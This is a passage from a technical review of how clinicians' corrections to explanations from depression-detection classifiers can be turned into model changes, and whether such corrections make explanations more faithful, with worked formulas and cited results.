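The calculation does not match the idea behind it. Adding "Tuesday comes after Monday" to the invented post would barely change the importance scores if the classifier gave it no weight, so the sentence would count as a faithful explanation. A sentence about insomnia could fail because it made the classifier give more weight to "can't sleep". The explanations would also come from general language models while a smaller classifier makes the prediction, so once again one model would be explaining another's prediction. The paper is a proposal and reports no faithfulness scores.

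### What clinicians' ratings establish

Ratings have the same limit as overlap scores, but they give developers information that overlap scores can't. In the CHiRPE study, the classifier was trained on 943 interview transcripts from 24 sites, and the 28 experts rated five explanation formats and two combinations of them. The questionnaire asked the experts to consider whether they understood why the system had made its decision. They saw only the displays, so their answers couldn't show whether the explanations were faithful to the system's reasoning.

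The two least popular formats, coloured highlights and plots of single words, were the closest to the classifier, since both showed the SHAP scores word by word. The highlights averaged 2.50 out of 5, little better than the plots. A chart that averaged the SHAP scores within each symptom domain was rated 3.71. Four options that used sentences or narratives all averaged above 4. The chart with a narrative was rated highest, but the differences among these four were not significant.

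Each of the preferred formats gives the clinician an imperfect picture of what the classifier used. The sentence format shows only the sentence that pushed the classifier hardest towards "high risk", so the clinician sees evidence on only one side. The narratives include a quotation from the original interview, though the classifier was given only machine-written summaries. One expert was unsure whether the system had received the full transcript or only the summary, and a clinician who doesn't know that can't tell what the system relied on.

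The preferred formats may still be faithful, and an average over a symptom domain may even be more reliable than the score of a single word. In a smaller exercise, five raters judged how well each format matched their own way of understanding symptoms, which is close to a pure measure of plausibility. Word plots scored 2.0 out of 7, and the chart with a narrative scored 6.0.

In *DepressionAgent*, two junior and three senior psychiatrists reviewed the system's reasoning for 30 videos without knowing the correct labels. On average, they rated the relevance of the evidence 3.65 out of 5, the coherence of the reasoning 3.71 and clinical usefulness 3.21. However, they agreed so little that these averages hardly reflect a shared view.

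Their written comments are more informative than the scores. In one video, the speaker made a general educational statement about suicide risk, and the system recorded it as the speaker's own experience. In another, it mistook the lyrics of background music for speech. It also read a complaint about uncomfortable bedding as a sign of lasting sleep disturbance. Clinicians can catch errors like these without knowing how the model works, because they only have to compare the explanation with the source. This is the best argument for asking them to review explanations even when faithfulness is unknown, since their review improves the record of the evidence whether or not it improves the model.

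The rating plan in PIFU shows how easily plausibility and faithfulness get mixed up. Priyadarshana and colleagues want 12 psychologists and psychiatrists to rate 200 explanations from 1 to 5 for consistency, reliability and professionalism. They say their plausibility measure is separate from faithfulness because it uses only expert ratings. But the top reliability rating requires the reasoning to be fully aligned with the model's decision-making, which the experts could not check.

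The formula that combines the ratings has a problem as well. For the *C* explanations of one post, with reliability ratings β and professionalism ratings γ, plausibility is

(1/C) · (Σβ ⊕ Σγ) / Σ(β·γ)

The paper does not define ⊕. If it means ordinary addition, the score would fall as the ratings rose: two explanations rated 1 on everything would have a plausibility of 1, while two rated 5 on everything would have a plausibility of 0.2. The paper reports no ratings, so this has not yet led to a wrong result, but anyone who adopts the framework would need to correct the formula first.

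### Written reasoning

Free-text explanations make faithfulness especially hard to judge, because a fluent paragraph reads like a record of how the model reached its answer. Whether it could be one depends partly on whether the model writes its reasons before its answer. Reasons written first are part of the input the model uses to generate the answer, while reasons written afterwards cannot have influenced it.

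A free-text explanation can come after the prediction, although Priyadarshana and colleagues describe such explanations as the first kind, in which the explanation comes before it. In an example from Bolegave and Bhattacharya, GPT-4.1 first says that the post shows signs of depression and then lists the evidence. A language model produces its text in order, so the list could not have contributed to that answer. The list may still be accurate if the same internal processing produced both, but a clinician who edited it would be changing text the model wrote after it had answered.

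The example also shows that the stated reasons can vary while the answer stays the same. The writer of the post used to function well and can now barely function. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4.1 gave this as evidence of both fatigue and loss of interest. With examples, it gave only loss of interest. Gemini's explanation listed it as a sign of fatigue or slowed movement. The experts had assigned none of these symptoms to the post; their list included difficulty concentrating and hopelessness. Yet each of the three explanations would look reasonable by itself. Some of the variation may be random, because the researchers used a setting that lets a model's wording differ between runs. A clinician who struck out "loss of interest" might therefore be correcting a reason that the model would not have given on another run.

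Even when a model gives its reasons before its answer, the answer may not depend on them. Researchers can test this by corrupting the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Priyadarshana and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Tamera Lanham and others, in which corrupted explanations led a language model to a different prediction. For the invented post, a researcher could change "the writer reports insomnia" to "the writer sleeps well" and ask the model to continue to its answer. If such edits never changed the answer, the model would not be using the stated reasoning to reach it.

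If changing a sentence in the model's reasoning changes its answer, the model must have used that sentence, but it might also have used something the reasoning left out. To find an omission, the researcher has to change the post itself. Suppose the model's answer switches from "depressed" to "not depressed" when "my therapist changed my meds" is deleted from the post, but its written reasons mention only sleep and loss of interest. Those reasons are incomplete, even if changing them also changes the answer. For explanation correction, omissions matter more than stated reasons the model didn't use, because a clinician cannot strike out a reason that the model never gave.

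*DepressionAgent* offers some recent evidence that written reasoning can affect the answer. The system works in stages, each with its own prompt, and most stages receive text that earlier ones wrote. One stage argues that the person is at risk, another looks for counter-evidence and a third decides. Where the transcript and the recorded behaviour point to different labels, a further stage writes an account of the conflict and sends the case back for reconsideration. In a test on 885 videos, this reconsideration corrected 111 wrong labels and made 59 right ones wrong. The written account prompted these changes, but reconsideration also gave the model another pass over the evidence, and the researchers did not test whether a corrupted account would have had a different effect.

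In some cases, a reader can also tell from the design that part of the record did not determine the final label. Whenever the first decision is "low risk", the system discards it and makes a new one from the transcript and a fresh review of the transcript. The record still includes the earlier comparison of speech, behaviour and text. A psychiatrist who corrected a mistake about facial expression in such a case would improve the record, but the correction could affect the label only if it changed the first decision to "high risk".

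## How a correction is turned into a change in the model

In the running example, the clinician has struck out "therapist" and "meds" and marked the two symptom clauses, but these edits do not change the classifier by themselves. A developer has to use them to change either the classifier's weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) or the text it receives.

A person can directly correct some older, very simple classifiers, which store a single weight for each word and label, by lowering the weight of "therapist" by hand. In one system that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe, the software raised a word's weight by 20% for the label a user said it supported and lowered it by 20% for the other label. They add that it isn't clear why the designers chose 20%. In a modern language model, the effect of "therapist" depends on a very large number of weights that also process every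 other word, so developers need less direct methods.

### Two instructions in one correction

Striking out a word and marking a phrase are different instructions, and a classifier can follow one without following the other. If the clinician only strikes out "therapist" and "meds", a classifier could comply by relying on "changed" instead. A classifier could also give more weight to the two symptom clauses, if those are all the clinician marks, and still use "therapist" as before. The clinician has also left "my", "changed" and the second "my" without comment, and the methods make different assumptions about these words.

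Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues compared six correction methods on images in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) and saw both problems. In pictures of clothing with a misleading square added to each, the one method that only rewarded use of the right regions did not raise the classifier's low accuracy. In photographs of skin lesions, some of which contained a coloured patch, a method that penalised use of the patch produced a classifier that responded to the dark corners of the picture, a second shortcut that nobody had rejected. Friedrich and colleagues recommend collecting feedback on both right and wrong reasons. They also argue that people usually find it easier to name a wrong reason than a right one. That may be less true of depression, since the diagnostic criteria list what a clinician should look for.

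### Extra training examples

Teso and Kersting's CAIPI procedure uses only the words the clinician strikes out. For each one, the software makes *c* copies of the post, with *c* chosen by the developer. In each copy, it keeps the label but replaces the rejected word with a random word, a chosen alternative or a word from another post with the same label. The software then adds the original and the copies to the training data and retrains the model.

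The clinician only has to click on two words to reject them. With *c* = 3, this produces six copies of the invented post, all labelled "depressed". One might end "my landlord changed my meds" and another "my therapist changed my locks". The copies are called counterexamples because each has the same label as the original post but lacks one of the rejected words.

Teso and Kersting explain the effect for a type of linear classifier, which gives a post the score w · φ(x) + b. Here φ(x) records the features of the post, w holds their weights and b is a constant. If two copies x̄₁ and x̄₂ differ only in the replaced word and the classifier has to give them the same score, then

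w · (φ(x̄₁) − φ(x̄₂)) = 0

This holds only if the two replacement words have equal weight. If the same condition also applied to the original post, "therapist" would have no more weight than "landlord". In practice, the copies push the classifier towards this condition but do not guarantee it.

The correction can have a weak effect because the posts that created the shortcut are still in the data. Suppose a training set has 100 "depressed" posts, of which 80 mention a therapist, and 100 "not depressed" posts, of which 10 do. The odds of "depressed" are 80 to 10 among posts that mention a therapist and 20 to 90 among the others, so a mention multiplies the odds by 36. If a clinician corrects all 80 posts and the software adds one counterexample for each, the multiplier falls to 7.2. Bringing it close to 1, which would mean no association, takes nine counterexamples per post, and the training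 set then has 820 "depressed" posts and 100 others. Unless the developer compensates for this imbalance, the retrained classifier may label far too many people depressed. A real classifier also uses other words, so these figures show only the direction of the effect. Collecting "not depressed" posts that mention a therapist, such as posts by recovered patients, would weaken the association directly, but CAIPI cannot create them from this correction.

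If the software takes replacement words from other "depressed" posts, it may replace "therapist" with "psychiatrist", which is the same shortcut in another form. Each copy also changes only one rejected word, so the copy without "therapist" still contains "meds". In the image comparison by Friedrich and colleagues, counterexamples needed the most corrections of the six methods and were harmed most by incomplete corrections. Teso and Kersting tested CAIPI with a simulated annotator who found every wrong word and made no mistakes. They suggest giving counterexamples less weight in training when the corrections come from less reliable people.

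Developers can also make training texts from the phrases the clinician marked. The simplest version adds "I can't sleep" and "nothing feels worth doing" as separate texts, each labelled "depressed". This needs no change to the training method and no further work from the clinician, but the labels are clinically wrong. A clinician wouldn't diagnose depression from "I can't sleep" alone, and a classifier trained on many such fragments might flag people who sleep badly for other reasons, such as new parents. Labelling the fragments by symptom ("sleep trouble", "loss of interest") avoids the problem if the model's task is to find symptoms.

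A less crude method uses the post with the evidence taken out. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) includes, as a baseline, a 2007 method by Omar Zaidan and others in which people's rationales help set the boundary of a linear classifier. The training requires the classifier to be less sure of the label once the rationale *r* is gone:

f(x) − f(x∖r) ≥ μ

Here f is the classifier's score for the label and μ is the smallest acceptable drop. This turns the comprehensiveness measure into a training goal. For the invented post, the classifier would have to score "my therapist changed my meds" at least μ lower than the full post. It would not have to label that fragment "not depressed", which would also be false.

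Marked passages can also train a separate step that identifies evidence. *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (2016) describes a network that first estimates how likely each sentence is to be a rationale, then uses those estimates to classify the whole document. The clinician's marks serve as examples of evidence, so individual passages don't need their own diagnoses. But if a clinician marked only some of the evidence, this would train the first step to treat the rest as unimportant.

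When a clinician writes a correction as free text, a system can use it to label many texts. Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, describe systems that translate a written reason into a rule and apply it to unlabelled text. For example, "The writer reports insomnia and a loss of interest" might become a rule that assigns "depressed" to any post that mentions both. The rule could label thousands of posts, but it could also wrongly label a mother as depressed when she is describing her son's symptoms.

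### A penalty during training

Explanation regularisation leaves the training texts alone and changes what counts as an error:

total loss = classification loss + λ × explanation loss

Training adjusts the weights to minimize the total loss. The classification loss is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The explanation loss is high when the model's attributions differ from what the clinician marked, and λ sets how much this loss counts toward the total.

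Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, base the explanation loss on gradients. A gradient measures how quickly the output changes when one part of the input changes slightly. Their full loss is

L = − Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term, the classification loss, compares the predicted probabilities ŷ with the correct labels y over every text *n* and label *k*. In the second term, Aₙⱼ is 1 if a person has marked input *j* of text *n* as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so only those inputs add to the penalty. The third is a standard term that penalizes large weights θ.

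For the invented post, A is 1 for "therapist" and "meds" and 0 for the other ten words. Suppose the gradients for the two rejected words are 0.8 and 0.6. The penalty before multiplying by λ₁ is 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.00. If retraining reduces the gradients to 0.2 and 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.05. The phrases the clinician marked do not affect this calculation. Ross and colleagues chose to penalise only irrelevant inputs because they could not say in advance how large a relevant input's gradient should be. It may rightly be small when the model already gives its answer a high probability.

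They also preferred a penalty to deleting the rejected inputs, since people's marks may be imprecise. If "therapist" helps to predict the label, the classifier can keep using it and incur the penalty. The developer controls the strength of the penalty through λ₁, which Ross and colleagues advise setting so that the first two terms are of similar size.

When there are only two labels, the gradient in the second term equals (1 − 2p) · ∂z/∂x, where *p* is the probability of "depressed" and *z* is the logarithm of its odds. This is zero at p = 0.5, however strongly "therapist" affects the odds. The penalty therefore has the least effect on posts where the classifier is undecided, even though one word can change the label of those posts and active learning tends to select them for review. A developer who combined the penalty with active learning would do better to penalise the gradient of *z*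 directly.

Ross and colleagues needed about 1,000 annotated examples to switch a network from one rule to another, or 50 if every batch of training data included some of them. Friedrich and colleagues found that a few dozen corrections could be enough. Both results come from simple images in which the researchers knew where the unwanted clue was. A text classifier can pick up the same clue from "therapist", "counsellor" or "my Tuesday appointment", so it will probably need more corrections.

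In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) showed that the same user feedback can be used for either method. Their system, which they used with experts on plant disease, turns the rejected regions of an image into either counterexamples or the mask A. They also moved the penalty from the raw input to a late layer of the network, where the features are more abstract. A language-model developer could do something similar, in the hope of penalising reliance on the idea of being in treatment as well as on the word "therapist".

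XMD (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2022), a tool for ordinary users, accepts both of the clinician's instructions. Its web page shows a text with its attributions, and a person clicks on a word to remove it from the explanation or add it. A removed word gets a target score of 0 and an added word a target of 1. The software then retrains the model with a penalty on the squared or absolute difference between the model's attribution scores and these targets. For feedback on single texts, XMD shows only those the model labelled correctly, because the attributions are reasons for the predicted label, even when that label is wrong.

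The two kinds of click may have very unequal effects. Suppose XMD's scores resembled the LIME weights in the running example: 0.41 for "therapist", 0.33 for "meds" and 0.04 for each of the seven words in the symptom clauses. The squared differences would add up to 0.28 for the two removed words and 6.45 for the seven added words, so more than 95% of the penalty would come from the symptom clauses. Retraining could then cut most of the penalty without lowering the score for "therapist". How far this happens in practice depends on how the developer scales the scores.

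In a small test with two graduate students, correcting the explanation for one text in XMD took about 60 seconds, compared with about 110 seconds for marking the important words from scratch. The texts were not clinical.

### Training the attention weights

Attention supervision applies the penalty to the model's attention, using the phrases the clinician marked. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain*, used it on tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago. An earlier classifier had often relied on words such as "a" and "on" to label a tweet aggressive. In tweets they considered aggressive, domain experts highlighted the smallest set of words whose removal would have changed their label.

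If an expert highlights *d* words, each of them gets a target attention of 1/d and every other word gets 0. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another:

KL(A* ‖ A) = Σ (1/d) · log[(1/d) / A(i)]

The sum covers the highlighted words, A* is the target and A(i) is the model's attention to word *i*. Zhong and colleagues multiplied this term by λ = 4 and added it to the classification loss.

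The two symptom clauses contain seven words, so each word has a target of 1/7, or about 0.14. Suppose the classifier gives 0.35 of its attention to "therapist", 0.25 to "meds" and 0.04 to each of the other ten words. The divergence is log(0.143 / 0.04) = 1.27. If retraining raises the attention on each of the seven words to 0.12, the divergence falls to 0.17. The formula has no term for "therapist", but attention sums to 1, so raising it on the symptom clauses leaves less for the other words, including "my" and "changed", which the clinician left alone.

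An equal share for every highlighted word is a crude target, since "I" gets as much as "sleep". When several people have marked the same text, the developer can use graded targets. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of doing this for hate speech, where annotators often highlight different words. Suppose three clinicians all mark "can't sleep", two of them also mark "nothing feels worth doing" and one marks "meds". A majority vote would drop "meds". A graded target could give "can't" and "sleep" 0.20 each, the next four words 0.13 each and "meds" 0.07, which would keep the view of the one clinician who thought the medication mattered.

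Some clinical judgements don't rest on words that a clinician could highlight. Of the 329 aggressive tweets that Zhong and colleagues studied, 274 contained words that explained the label, while the label for the other 55 depended on context outside the text. A clinician who thinks a post is worrying because the writer used to post every day and has now been silent for a month would also have no words to highlight.

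A more basic weakness is that attention applies to a processed version of each word, which in a BERT-type model already contains information from the rest of the post. The model could attend to "sleep" and still receive information about "therapist" through that position. Such models also have many sets of attention weights, and the developer has to choose which to supervise. Training could then correct the chosen sets while the model still uses the shortcut through the others.

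### Switching features off

With FIND, people judge parts of the model instead of single predictions. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) built it for text classifiers that turn a text into a list of numbers, called features, and then combine the features to choose a label. For each feature, the software shows a word cloud of the phrases in the training data that activate it most strongly. A reviewer says which label the cloud suggests, if any. The software disables the feature if the answer doesn't match how the model uses it.

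In a depression classifier, one cloud might show "my therapist", "new meds" and "therapist said". If a clinician answers that these phrases fit either label, the software switches the feature off by setting its column in a table Q to zero:

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q) f + b)

Here f is the list of features, W holds their weights for each label, and b is a constant for each label. Q starts with a 1 in every cell, ⊙ multiplies W and Q cell by cell, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. The developer then retrains W and b on the original data without changing the part of the model that produces the features.

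The clinician's edits to the invented post don't directly help here, because the clinician has to review every feature, not every post. Reviewing every feature was manageable in the networks that Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested, which had 30 features each, but BERT-base, a small language model by current standards, has 768. The researchers suggest that reviewing whole attention heads, the components that compute the sets of attention weights, may be more efficient for such models.

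A feature may also respond to good and bad evidence at once. In a test on short biographies, the classifier had to tell surgeons from nurses without using gender. Some features responded to phrases such as "his surgical expertise". Most reviewers kept them because surgery was clearly relevant, so the gender clue stayed in the model. A clinician reviewing a feature that responds to "therapist says I'm not sleeping" would likewise have to either keep the word "therapist" as a shortcut or discard a symptom.

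Retraining on the original data also risks raising the weight of any remaining feature that responds to "appointment" or "insurance", because the data still includes the posts that made "therapist" predictive.

### Corrections for large language models

A clinic that uses a large language model through a company's online service may be unable to change the model's weights, but it can still store corrections and add them to later prompts. Cao and colleagues' two memories work on this principle. When a new post arrives, the software converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares that list with those of the stored posts, and copies the few most similar posts into the prompt with the clinician's edits. A correction can affect the next similar post within minutes, and the clinic can remove it just as quickly.

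The search determines whether the edit affects the right posts. A search by overall meaning might match the invented post with another about insomnia, where the edit about "therapist" doesn't help, and miss a cheerful post that mentions a therapist, where it is needed. The search could also put two clinicians' contradictory edits in the same prompt. Even if the search works, the model may leave "therapist" out of its written reasons but choose the label as before. Reusing edits also creates a privacy problem, since one patient's words would become part of the prompt for another patient.

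Fine-tuning does change the weights. The developer collects posts with explanations that clinicians have checked or rewritten, and trains the model to reproduce those explanations. For a post *x* and an approved explanation whose tokens are e₁, e₂ and so on, the loss is

− Σₜ log P(eₜ | x, e₁, …, eₜ₋₁)

so training makes each approved token more likely, given the post and the tokens before it. For the invented post, the target might be a sentence that cites the two symptom clauses, followed by "depressed".

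This loss rewards the model for leaving "therapist" out of its explanation but doesn't penalise it for using the word to make its decision. Fine-tuning could therefore remove the shortcut from the explanation and leave it in the decision. If the explanation has 30 tokens and the label has one, the label is also only one of the 31 tokens the model is trained to predict.

Developers can reduce the danger with the "explain and predict" design that Hartmann and Sonntag describe. One component reads the post and writes an explanation, and a second component chooses the label from the explanation alone. If the explanation leaves out the word "therapist", the second component never receives it. The word could still lead the first component to describe the symptoms in stronger terms.

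A reward model is a second model that predicts which explanations clinicians will prefer. The clinician compares two explanations of a post and picks the better one. An edited explanation can also supply the comparison, with the edited version as the winner. The developer fits the reward model *r* by minimising

− log σ( r(x, e₊) − r(x, e₋) )

where e₊ is the preferred explanation, e₋ is the rejected one, and σ converts the difference in scores into a probability. If the scores are 1.2 and 0.4, the reward model gives the clinician's choice a probability of 0.69, and training tries to raise it. The developer then either trains the language model to write explanations that score highly, or has it write several and shows the one with the best score. The second option leaves the language model's weights unchanged.

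Reward models usually need many comparisons, often thousands for general-purpose chatbots, because they have to score explanations that no clinician has seen. Their main weakness is that they learn to reward plausibility, because clinicians' choices reflect how plausible an explanation is rather than how faithful it is. A language model trained with such a reward model may become better at justifying whatever label it assigns.

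### How far one correction should reach

When the clinician strikes out "therapist" in the invented post, they make the same click whether they mean that the word is irrelevant in this post, in every post, or only where the writer is reporting routine treatment. The click is also the same whether or not they want "psychologist" and "counsellor" struck out too.

Most of the methods determine how widely a correction applies without asking the clinician. A gradient penalty on one post changes weights that the model uses for all posts, so the correction also affects other posts to the extent that the model represents them as similar. In a prompt memory, a correction affects only the posts for which the search retrieves it. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni warn that improvements to individual predictions can add up to a worse model overall.

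XMD lets the user correct a word in a single text or in every text that contains it. For the second option, it lists the words with the highest average scores, and removing a word from the list sets its target score to 0 everywhere. Removing "therapist" would therefore affect posts such as "my therapist is worried I'll hurt myself", where the word may be relevant. Ross and colleagues reject a single list of irrelevant inputs because many features matter only in the context of particular examples. But correcting posts one at a time takes far longer, and the clinician can't be sure that the corrections will generalise.

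Clinicians could make a correction more precise by specifying when it applies. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe a system for detecting hate speech in which people write conditional rules, for example that two words should count for more when one comes directly before the other. A clinician could write that "therapist" should count for less beside a change of treatment but keep its score beside a concern about self-harm. Such rules are closer to how clinicians reason, but writing them is slower than clicking and requires some training.

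Developers have little evidence for choosing among the methods. Hartmann and Sonntag found almost no studies that compared ways of learning from explanations on the same task. The figures below come from general text or images, and some methods have no figures.

| Method | What the clinician does | Changes the model's weights? | Corrections needed | A likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples (CAIPI) | Strikes out words | Yes | The most of six methods tested on images | The original posts keep the shortcut alive |
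| Gradient penalty | Strikes out words | Yes | From a few dozen to about 1,000 on simple images | The model moves to another shortcut |
| XMD | Removes or adds words, in one text or in all | Yes | Not established | One kind of click outweighs the other |
| Attention supervision | Highlights the evidence | Yes | 274 highlighted tweets in one study; minimum unknown | Information about rejected words arrives by another route |
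| Rationales as extra texts | Highlights the evidence | Yes | Not established | A fragment gets a label it doesn't justify |
| FIND | Judges a word cloud for every feature | Yes, in the final layer | 30 judgements for a small network, 768 for BERT-base | One feature mixes symptoms with shortcuts |
| Stored corrections in prompts | Edits the explanation | No | One can affect a similar post | The search retrieves the wrong correction |
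| Fine-tuning on checked explanations | Checks or rewrites explanations | Yes | Not established | The shortcut disappears only from the explanation |
| Reward model | Chooses between explanations | Only if the developer trains the language model on the scores | Often thousands of comparisons | The model becomes more persuasive, not sounder |

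## Whether correction makes explanations more faithful

Most methods for applying a correction change the model's weights, but the third premise requires a more specific change. After the clinician rejects "therapist" and "meds", the classifier has to rely on those words less. A new explanation can't confirm this if the correction was applied through explanation regularisation, which rewards the classifier for giving high scores to the words the clinician prefers. The high scores could move to "I can't sleep" and "nothing feels worth doing" whether the classifier had changed how it decides or only how it scores the words.

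### Agreement rose only on the trained method

The most direct test comes from general text. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained a small language model to label film-review sentences as positive or negative. Nobody had marked which words were reasons for the labels, so a fixed procedure derived rationales for the 6,920 training sentences from people's sentiment ratings of individual phrases. The training added a penalty for the average gap between the model's attributions and the rationale. Ferreira and colleagues ran every version 15 times from different random starting points, since a single run can be unusually good or bad.

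They guided the model through one of three attribution methods at a time. The simplest was the attention in the model's top layer. Attention rollout combines the attention from every layer, and input × gradient multiplies a word's input values by their gradients. They also calculated attributions with ALTI and DecompX, which trace how information from each word passes through the whole model and were not used in training. If guidance had made the model rely more on the rationale words, those words should also have received higher attributions under ALTI and DecompX.

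The table gives the results for guidance through top-layer attention. Each score is the percentage chance that a word inside the rationale gets a higher attribution than a word outside it, so random attributions would score 50.

| Attribution method | Without guidance | With attention guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention (the trained method) | 35.6 | 78.6 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 |
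| Input × gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 |
| DecompX, including the final classifier | 58.5 | 58.4 |
| DecompX, without the final classifier | 57.5 | 57.8 |

Apart from the first row, the results give almost no support for the conclusion that the model had learned to use the right words. Even the rise in ALTI may be partly an artefact, because ALTI is calculated partly from the top layer's attention. When Ferreira and colleagues trained a model on the attention penalty alone, with no classification task, ALTI rose to 78.2 while both versions of DecompX fell to about 52.

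Attribution methods only estimate which words influence a model's output, so the reliability of the check depends on the method used. Ferreira and colleagues tested all six methods on the unguided model by deleting words, and ALTI and DecompX identified the influential words best. They also compared each method's word rankings before and after guidance. For every method except top-layer attention, the rankings changed about as little as they did between two unguided runs.

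### How a model can satisfy the penalty

Attention on "sleep" can still bring in information about "therapist", because the lower layers have already mixed information from the two words. Training can therefore move the top layer's attention to "sleep" while the lower layers go on using "therapist". Ferreira and colleagues calculated agreement for each layer and found that attention guidance had changed only the top one.

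Attention rollout can detect this indirect route. For each layer, it takes the table A of attention weights between positions and averages it with the identity matrix I, which represents the information that each position carries up unchanged. It then multiplies the layers together:

R = (½A_top + ½I) · … · (½A₁ + ½I)

Suppose a two-layer classifier gives "sleep" 0.9 of its top-layer attention and "therapist" 0.1. In the lower layer, the "sleep" position gives 0.2 of its attention to itself and 0.8 to "therapist", while the "therapist" position attends only to itself. Rollout treats the "sleep" position as 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 "sleep" and 0.4 "therapist". Leaving aside the share that the output position keeps for itself, "therapist" accounts for 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.46 of the total. A penalty on top-layer attention would use the 0.1 instead, so it would correct little.

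Rollout is harder to satisfy superficially, but in the standard set-up guidance through rollout did almost nothing. Agreement measured by rollout itself rose only from 27.9 to 28.7. The penalty stayed at 0.064, twice the 0.032 that the model could reach when trained on the penalty alone. Ferreira and colleagues had chosen the training settings for good classification, and those settings did little to reduce the penalty. Guidance through input × gradient had a similarly small effect, raising agreement from 50.7 to 53.8. With results like these in a clinic, a developer would collect the corrections and retrain the classifier, but its explanations and decisions would change little.

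### Forcing the model to use the marked words

Ferreira and colleagues then made the penalty a condition of the training:

minimise the classification loss, subject to explanation loss ≤ b

They set the limit *b* close to the lowest explanation loss that the model could reach. With rollout as the guided method, this changed the model. Agreement measured by rollout rose from 27.9 to 89.1. It also rose when measured by methods that were not guided, from 59.0 to 87.9 for ALTI and from 57.5 to 81.3 for DecompX without the final classifier. With top-layer attention as the guided method, even this strict limit did not change agreement measured by DecompX.

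So training on rationales can change what a model relies on, but in this experiment the change made the model less accurate, both on sentences from the original source and on reviews from other sources. The table shows F1 scores multiplied by 100 and averaged over the 15 runs. "Movies" contains full-length film reviews, which are far longer than the training sentences, and the Yelp reviews are of businesses.

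| Training | Original source | Movies | Yelp | IMDb | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Penalty on attention | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Penalty on rollout | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 84.2 |
| Penalty on input × gradient | 94.1 | 91.1 | 94.7 | 91.3 | 84.3 |
| Strict condition on attention | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 |
| Strict condition on rollout | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
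| Strict condition on input × gradient | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

The ordinary penalty on attention gave small gains on all four new sources, although the model relied on much the same words as before. Ferreira and colleagues attribute much of the gain to fewer bad runs. On Movies, the standard deviation between runs fell from 4.4 points to 2.4. The strict conditions on rollout and input × gradient changed what the model relied on, but those models did worse on every source. When Ferreira and colleagues compared individual runs, better agreement with rationales did not predict better scores on new data.

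These results seriously weaken the argument that correction helps because it makes a model use better evidence, but they don't show that relying on clinically sound evidence makes a classifier worse. The strict condition is extreme because it allows almost no attribution outside the rationale, and some unmarked words matter. In "my son can't sleep", a clinician might mark only "can't sleep", but a classifier that ignored "my son" would assign the symptom to the wrong person. Ferreira and colleagues suggest looking for a better balance, for example by letting the model learn which layers to guide. They tested only one model on one task, and no expert wrote the rationales.

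### Reports of more faithful explanations

Other researchers report that training on human rationales made explanations both more plausible and more faithful. Their results conflict less with those of Ferreira and colleagues than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things.

In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained a BERT classifier while guiding one of its 144 attention heads toward words that annotators had highlighted in about 20,000 English posts. The tokens with the highest attention in that head served as the explanation. Agreement with the annotators, measured by overlapping passages on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.02 without guidance to 0.57 at the strongest setting. The classification score changed little, from 0.67 to 0.69.

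To measure faithfulness, they removed the explanation's words and recorded the effect. The training loss did not include this test, so to that extent it was independent. The results were mixed:

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention of an unguided BERT | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| The guided head | 0.417 | −0.013 |

The negative sufficiency score means that the model was slightly more confident when it read only the highlighted words. Eilertsen and colleagues suggest that the rest of the post had been distracting it. They may be right, but the score is weak evidence of faithfulness. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, compared sufficiency scores for four small language models on several tasks, including hate speech. They concluded that the score mostly reflects how the rest of the text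 affects the prediction and is of little use as an absolute measure of the rationale. The two rows are also only loosely comparable, because the figures for the unguided BERT come from a 2021 study by Binny Mathew and others. Eilertsen and colleagues trained a version without guidance, but their comparison of guidance strengths covers agreement, accuracy and fairness, not the deletion scores.

Even a clear improvement in faithfulness would not have settled the third premise. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes a model, so it can improve without any change in the model. Most hate-speech classifiers, for example, probably rely on slurs already. Training an attention head to point to slurs would then make the explanation more faithful without correcting the classifier.

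Eilertsen and colleagues also found that it made little difference which part of the model they guided. They tried each of the 12 heads in one layer, and agreement with the annotators was always between 0.53 and 0.55. They present this as a sign that the method is robust. But if any one head can learn to match the annotators while the classifications stay about as accurate, the match may have little to do with how the model classifies.

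In one reported example, the output changed along with the attention. Annotators had labelled a post comparing refugees to rabid foxes as hate speech. The unguided model gave that label a probability of 7%, and the guided model, whose attention fell on the words of the comparison, gave it 39%. Both still chose the milder label "offensive". A single post can't show that the guidance caused the change, since two training runs of the same model also differ.

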